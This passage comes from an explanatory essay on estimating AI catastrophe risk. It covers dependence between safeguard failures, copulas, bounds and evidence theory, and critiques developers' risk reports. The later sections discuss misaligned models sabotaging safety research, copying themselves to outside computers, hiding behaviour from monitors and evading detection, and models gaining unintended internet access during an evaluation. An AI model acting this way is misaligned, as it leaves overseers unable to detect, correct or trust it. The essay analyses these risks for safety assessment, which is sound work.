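Jackson and colleagues also note that a standard network cannot contain loops, so it cannot directly represent attackers who adapt to the monitoring while the monitoring adapts to them. Touzet and colleagues add that the diagram is a strong assumption and hard to validate, although critics can at least inspect it. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend networks only for steps of a safety case whose subclaims depend on each other in complicated ways. Someone has to design each network by hand, because the argument in a safety case does not record these relationships.

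### Copulas

Sometimes an analyst can estimate how strongly two risks are correlated but not why. A copula is a function that joins separate probability distributions into a joint one:

P(X ≤ x and Y ≤ y) = C(F(x), G(y))

Here F(x) is the probability that X is at most x, G(y) is the probability that Y is at most y, and C is the copula. X and Y are independent when C(u, v) = u × v. The analyst can estimate F and G separately and then choose C, without assuming that either risk causes the other.

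Choosing C is the difficult part. In the capability model, any two safeguards fail together 2.5 per cent of the time, which is a correlation of 0.39. The most familiar copula, the Gaussian, takes its pattern of dependence from the normal distribution. It can match both the 5.9 per cent failure rate for each safeguard and the 2.5 per cent for each pair, but it then gives about a 1.5 per cent chance that all three fail, compared with the model's 1.25 per cent. With the same single and pairwise rates, the chance that all three fail could be anywhere from 0 to 2.5 per cent.

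The choice of copula matters more for extreme events. If two yearly losses are joined by a Gaussian copula with a correlation of 0.5, and one reaches a level it exceeds only once in 100 years, the chance that the other reaches its own 100-year level is about 13 per cent. For 10,000-year levels, the chance is only about 2 per cent. A Gaussian copula therefore makes the most extreme losses almost independent, which is wrong if one unexpectedly capable AI system could cause both. Other copulas keep extreme losses linked, but choosing among them requires data on joint extremes, which nobody has for AI.

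### Bounds

An analyst who does not want to assume a particular dependence can report bounds and then narrow them with the available evidence. If one safeguard's failure never makes another's less likely, the lower bound on the probability that all three fail rises from 0 to 0.02 per cent, the figure if they fail independently. If tests show that one pair fails together 2.5 per cent of the time, the upper bound falls from 5.9 to 2.5 per cent.

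A probability box extends this idea to a whole distribution. For every size of loss, it gives a lowest and a highest probability that the loss will exceed that size. Suppose each of two scenarios has a 1 per cent chance of causing more than $10 billion of damage in a year. Their total can exceed $20 billion only if at least one of them exceeds $10 billion, so the probability that the total exceeds $20 billion is at most 2 per cent, however the scenarios are related.

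Bounds need the least information of all these tools, but they may be too wide to settle a decision. They also protect only against errors about dependence. If a safeguard is estimated to fail 5.9 per cent of the time but actually fails 15 per cent, the upper bound of 5.9 per cent may be wrong.

### Belief and Plausibility

Andrew Lohn thinks a single probability is a poor way to express ignorance. Lohn's *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026) proposes two measures from evidence theory, a branch of mathematics. Belief is the strength of the evidence for a claim, and plausibility is 1 minus the strength of the evidence against it.

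Lohn's example is a die with three visible sides, one with a star and two blank. The Belief that it will land on a star is 1/6, since only one side is known to have a star. The Plausibility is 4/6, because the three hidden sides might all have stars. Someone who judged by the visible sides alone would give a probability of 1/3.

A triplet [C, N, I] represents an expert's view of a catastrophe, where C is certainty that it will happen, N is certainty that it won't, and I is ignorance. The three add up to 1. Belief is C and Plausibility is C + I. Lohn applies this to a study in which a group worried about AI put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 25 per cent and a group of sceptics put it at 0.1 per cent. Both groups could have a Belief of 0.0005, if the worried group's triplet were [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] and the sceptics' were [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5]. They would then agree on the evidence for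 catastrophe and disagree only about the evidence against it and how much they don't know.

To combine the estimates of two experts who are 15 and 20 per cent certain of catastrophe, the analyst must first decide what the other 85 and 80 per cent mean. Suppose they represent certainty that no catastrophe will happen. Multiplying the experts' figures gives 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 for agreement on catastrophe and 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68 for agreement on none, leaving 0.29 for conflict. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and divides the rest by 0.71, so the Belief and Plausibility of catastrophe are both 0.042. Yager's rule treats the conflict as ignorance, so Belief is 0.03 and Plausibility is 0.32.

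Both rules are for experts with independent evidence. For experts who have interpreted the same evidence differently, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which takes the geometric mean of the experts' values for each entry and rescales the results to add up to 1. The table gives Belief and then Plausibility. In the last row, the analyst treats each expert as 30 per cent reliable and counts the other 70 per cent as ignorance.

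| What the other 85 and 80 per cent mean | Dempster | Yager | Pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | 0.32, 1 | 0.32, 1 | 0.17, 1 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | 0.042, 0.042 | 0.03, 0.32 | 0.17, 0.17 |
| Certainty of none, but experts 30% reliable | 0.078, 0.58 | 0.076, 0.59 | 0.052, 0.75 |

The same two statements can therefore produce a Belief anywhere from 0.03 to 0.32. Part of that spread comes from different assumptions about whether the experts are independent. If both experts formed their views from the same articles, the 0.32 in the first row counts those articles twice, and 0.17 is more reasonable. Lohn accepts that having several rules with different results is an important shortcoming.

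Converting a triplet back into a probability is also a problem. Lohn uses C / (C + N), which leaves out ignorance. If an expert has slight evidence for a catastrophe and none against it, [0.001, 0, 0.999], the formula gives a probability of 1, which should not be used to calculate expected harm.

Lohn's practical advice is easier to accept, namely that anyone who asks an expert for a probability should also ask how strong the evidence is for the event and how strong it is against it. An analyst who knew only the three safeguards' individual failure rates would give a joint failure a Belief of 0 and a Plausibility of 5.9 per cent. These values match the Fréchet bounds, but Lohn warns that Belief and Plausibility are not always bounds on a probability when the evidence conflicts.

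### The cost of modelling dependence

A model with n uncertain parameters has n(n − 1) / 2 pairs of parameters, so five parameters give ten pairs and ten give 45. Jackson and colleagues report that most current AI risk models assume independence instead of estimating the dependence within each pair. They consider this assumption rarely justified, because a system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it escape detection.

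Even if the dependence between every pair were known, the three safeguards could all fail together anywhere from 0 to 2.5 per cent of the time. A full description of the dependence, covering pairs, triples and larger groups, takes 26 numbers for five safeguards and 1,013 for ten.

Jackson and colleagues describe a workshop where the experts doubted that more complex models are worth building with the data available. Each new correlation is itself uncertain and can add more uncertainty than it removes. A very detailed model may also look more accurate than it is. Jackson and colleagues see this as a strong practical argument for models with few parameters.

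This is a good reason to leave out detail, but not a shared cause. The capability model needs only three numbers for three identical safeguards (0.1, 0.01 and 0.5), and its result is 61 times the result from assuming independence. An analyst who has to simplify should merge some of the safeguards before dropping the capability level.

A small model is also easy to test by changing one number at a time. Doubling the 0.1 chance of high capability doubles the risk to 2.5 per cent. Raising the failure rate under high capability from 0.5 to 0.6 instead gives a risk of 2.2 per cent. Doubling the 0.01 failure rate under low capability makes almost no difference, so the developer need not measure it more precisely.

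### Agreement between models

Workshop participants were close to a consensus that the field needs several risk models instead of one. A model that is good for deciding whether a system has crossed a limit may not be the best for choosing between safeguards. Jackson and colleagues think that similar results from models with different assumptions justify more confidence, while differing results help identify the assumptions that matter most.

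They suggest averaging the models' results, as weather forecasters do with Bayesian model averaging, which gives more weight to models that have predicted well. Forecasters can learn those weights because they can compare predictions with the actual weather every day. Nobody can score models of AI catastrophes this way, so the weights would be a matter of judgment.

Agreement between models is evidence only about the assumptions on which they differ. Suppose five teams study the three safeguards. Four assume independence and get 0.02 per cent, and one includes capability in its model and gets 1.25 per cent. The average is 0.27 per cent, and every further team that assumed independence would lower it. But the four teams agree because they made the same untested assumption, so treating their results as four separate pieces of evidence is double counting. Giving each assumption equal weight,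 however many teams made it, raises the average to 0.64 per cent. Equal weights are also arbitrary, but they don't change when another team makes the same assumption. If all five teams also relied on the same capability benchmark, their agreement would not show that the benchmark was sound.

Jackson and colleagues also argue that models can give different estimates of a risk and still support the same decision. The earlier choice between adding a fourth safeguard and running better tests of capability supports their argument. In the capability model, the safeguard halves the risk and good test results cut it tenfold. Under independence, the reductions are 17-fold and 62-fold. Good test results reduce the risk more in both models, so the developer can choose the tests without resolving the 61-fold difference between the risk estimates. A regulator who has to compare the risk with a fixed limit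 does have to resolve that difference.

### What to tell a decision-maker

| What the analyst assumes about the three safeguards | Chance that all three fail |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 to 5.9% |
| A failure never makes another less likely | 0.02% to 5.9% |
| Independence | 0.02% |
| A shared capability level | 1.25% |
| The same pairwise rates, joined by a Gaussian copula | 1.5% |
| A shared capability level and a shared attack technique | 2.6% |

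The limit determines how much of this a decision-maker needs. If the limit is 10 per cent, the system passes even at the upper bound, and nobody has to model the dependence. If it is 1 per cent, the system passes under independence but fails under every specific model of dependence in the table. The decision then depends on the assumption about dependence, so the decision-maker should hear about that assumption first.

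The analyst might report a best estimate of 1 to 3 per cent, and add that the risk cannot exceed 5.9 per cent if the individual failure rates are right. The figure of 0.02 per cent should appear only with a warning that it assumes that the failures are independent, for which there is no evidence. It would also help to explain that the average of 1.25 per cent combines a 90 per cent chance that the risk is about one in a million with a 10 per cent chance that it is 12.5 per cent. The system is therefore either very safe or clearly unsafe, and a better test of capability could help to show which it is.

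### When the argument itself is wrong

All these figures depend on an argument that might be mistaken. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg examined this problem in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), with the safety of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, as their main example. When scientists calculate that a disaster has a one in a billion chance, that is its probability only if their argument is sound. The total also has to include the risk if the argument is wrong, as in Bloomfield and Rushby's formula for overall risk.

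Suppose the calculated chance of a disaster is one in a billion, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument behind that figure is flawed. If it is flawed, the disaster has a one in 1,000 chance of happening. The total chance of the disaster is about one in a million, which is 1,000 times the calculated figure. Refining the calculation to one in a trillion would hardly change the total.

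A flaw in an argument that a disaster is extremely unlikely removes one reason for believing that conclusion, though the risk may still be small for other reasons. A calculated risk of one in a billion is credible only if the argument behind it is extraordinarily reliable.

One flaw can also affect every branch of a calculation. Suppose three safeguards each have a calculated failure probability of one in 1,000. Each calculation has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, and if it is wrong, the safeguard fails half the time. If the errors are unrelated, the probability that all three safeguards fail is about two in ten million. If a single error affects all three calculations, perhaps because the same faulty grader marked every test, the probability is one in 800, nearly 6,000 times higher. When the analyst adds the probabilities of scenarios instead of multiplying those of safeguards, a shared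 error doesn't change the expected total, but it makes the estimates more likely to be too low together.

A mundane oversight can leave a safeguard switched off. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its bioweapon filters had been off for these chats over eleven months. Even an accurate estimate of the filters' miss rate would not have applied to these chats, because they never went through the filters.

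### How developers state their totals

Anthropic's reports are the most detailed public examples, and they state the total risk in words. In February 2026, Anthropic separately assessed eight pathways by which a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe, such as sabotaging safety research or copying itself to outside computers. It also included a heading for other pathways. In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview as very low, but higher than for previous models.

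The company's August report came closer to a formula. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that Anthropic defined the risk as the total expected catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour. It divided this into harm from naturally arising misalignment through the eight pathways, harm from such misalignment through any other pathway, and harm from misalignment that someone had deliberately engineered. For the eight pathways, it then added three terms, covering misalignment it already knew about, unknown misalignment that appears in a wide range of situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. Each term is a product:

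probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × fraction of the harm not prevented

Anthropic thus added kinds of misalignment, not pathways. Since these kinds are mutually exclusive, the sum should not count the same harm twice. But the entries are ratings such as "low" and "very low", which have no definite sum. If "very low" meant anything up to 0.1 per cent, eight separate risks with that rating could add up to 0.8 per cent, which most people would not call "very low".

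The report does identify its most important shared assumption, which is its first claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine the oversight that would reveal their misbehaviour. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic acknowledges many of its other claims would fail if this one were false.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 5 per cent chance that the models have strong covert capabilities. If they don't, widespread hidden misalignment exists with probability 0.01 and its harm goes unprevented with probability 0.05. If they do, these probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8. Multiplying the two averages gives 0.0017, but the correct probability that both happen is 0.0085, about five times as high. Mowshowitz makes a similar point without numbers, arguing that misalignment which has escaped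 detection is unlikely to have been mitigated. Anthropic claimed only that mitigation was "somewhat likely" in this case.

Three of the four reasons it gave for thinking widespread hidden misalignment very unlikely also depend on detection: monitoring had found none in earlier models, such behaviour would not be subtle, and its alignment tests give misalignment many chances to appear. The LessWrong post finds one of the four reasons weak but the four convincing together. However, these three reasons would all be weaker if the models could hide their behaviour, so together they provide less evidence than three independent reasons would.

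Anthropic also argued that a misaligned model would have to make many harmful attempts and that monitoring would probably catch at least one. If monitoring had an independent 20 per cent chance of catching each of 20 attempts, the chance of missing them all would be 1.2 per cent. If there were instead a 10 per cent chance that the model could evade monitoring entirely, and monitoring otherwise caught 22 per cent of attempts, the average detection rate would still be about 20 per cent. However, the chance of missing every attempt would rise to about 11 per cent. Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic would notice harmful attempts, because models in one of its evaluations had unintended internet access 141,006 times, and the company found this only in a later review prompted by events at OpenAI.

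Anthropic's argument in August supported a rating of "very low", but the company chose "low" to allow for uncertainty. It chose "low" again when it released Claude Fable 5.1, citing recent disclosures about its models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests. Raising the rating was a sensible response to doubt about the argument, and close to what Ord and colleagues would advise, but readers cannot tell whether the change represents a factor of two or a factor of 100. The August assessment also covered "Model 2". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company used this model heavily for its own coding and data generation, so outsiders had little other information about it.

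Outside reviewers can test such arguments if they see the evidence. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic promises to publish risk reports with some redactions and aims to have independent parties review them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, received non-public material for its review of the February report's section on automated research, in which Anthropic had rated the catastrophic risk very low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that the report did not adequately support this rating and criticised the rigour of the overall argument. This does not imply that the risk was high. When Mowshowitz wrote, the trust that can request an outside review of Anthropic's reports had not requested one for the August report.

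OpenAI has also adopted safety cases, which *Managing frontier AI risk* describes as evidence-based safety arguments. OpenAI requires reviews as a model moves from research to staff use and then to release. If two of these reviews rely on the same evaluation, the second gives little extra protection against a fault in that evaluation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, also applies its risk assessment to some models used only inside the company, where the concern is that a model might circumvent oversight.

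### Should regulators require numbers?

One argument for requiring numbers is that people understand verbal ratings differently. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the planning of the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, when officials interpreted a "fair chance" of success in different ways. Touzet and colleagues add that numbers make it easier to compare scenarios, find the steps where a safeguard would help most and check estimates against later data. A reader can also find a mistaken multiplication in a calculation, but can't tell from a verbal rating whether anyone multiplied at all.

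Numbers can also mislead. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that before the Challenger accident, engineers had serious doubts about the seals in cold weather, but managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the uncertainty. Touzet and colleagues warn that people give too much weight to figures that look precise. Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples showed that a confidence score can stay high when important evidence is missing. A numerical limit gives a developer a reason to choose assumptions that lower the estimate, and assuming independence can lower it 61-fold without changing any measured failure rate.

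Likelihood bands are a possible compromise. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend likelihood levels that each correspond to a stated range of odds, which suits risks with little historical data. Such bands can be added, at least to give an upper bound, whereas words with no defined range cannot.

Developers may have good reasons to keep some figures secret, since a published miss rate could help an attacker. Workshop participants suggested that a risk model's structure is often more useful to outsiders and less sensitive than its exact inputs. A developer could therefore publish which claims rely on the same evaluation, monitor or assumption, and give the numbers only to the regulator and outside reviewers.

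The case for numerical estimates is strongest when a regulator has to enforce a limit. Jackson and colleagues think enforcement may require cautious assumptions and upper bounds, while rougher estimates may be enough for choosing between safeguards. A regulator could start by asking for an upper bound on the total risk that holds under any dependence. If that bound is below the limit, the developer need not model the dependence. If it is above, the developer would have to provide evidence for any assumption about dependence used to lower the estimate.
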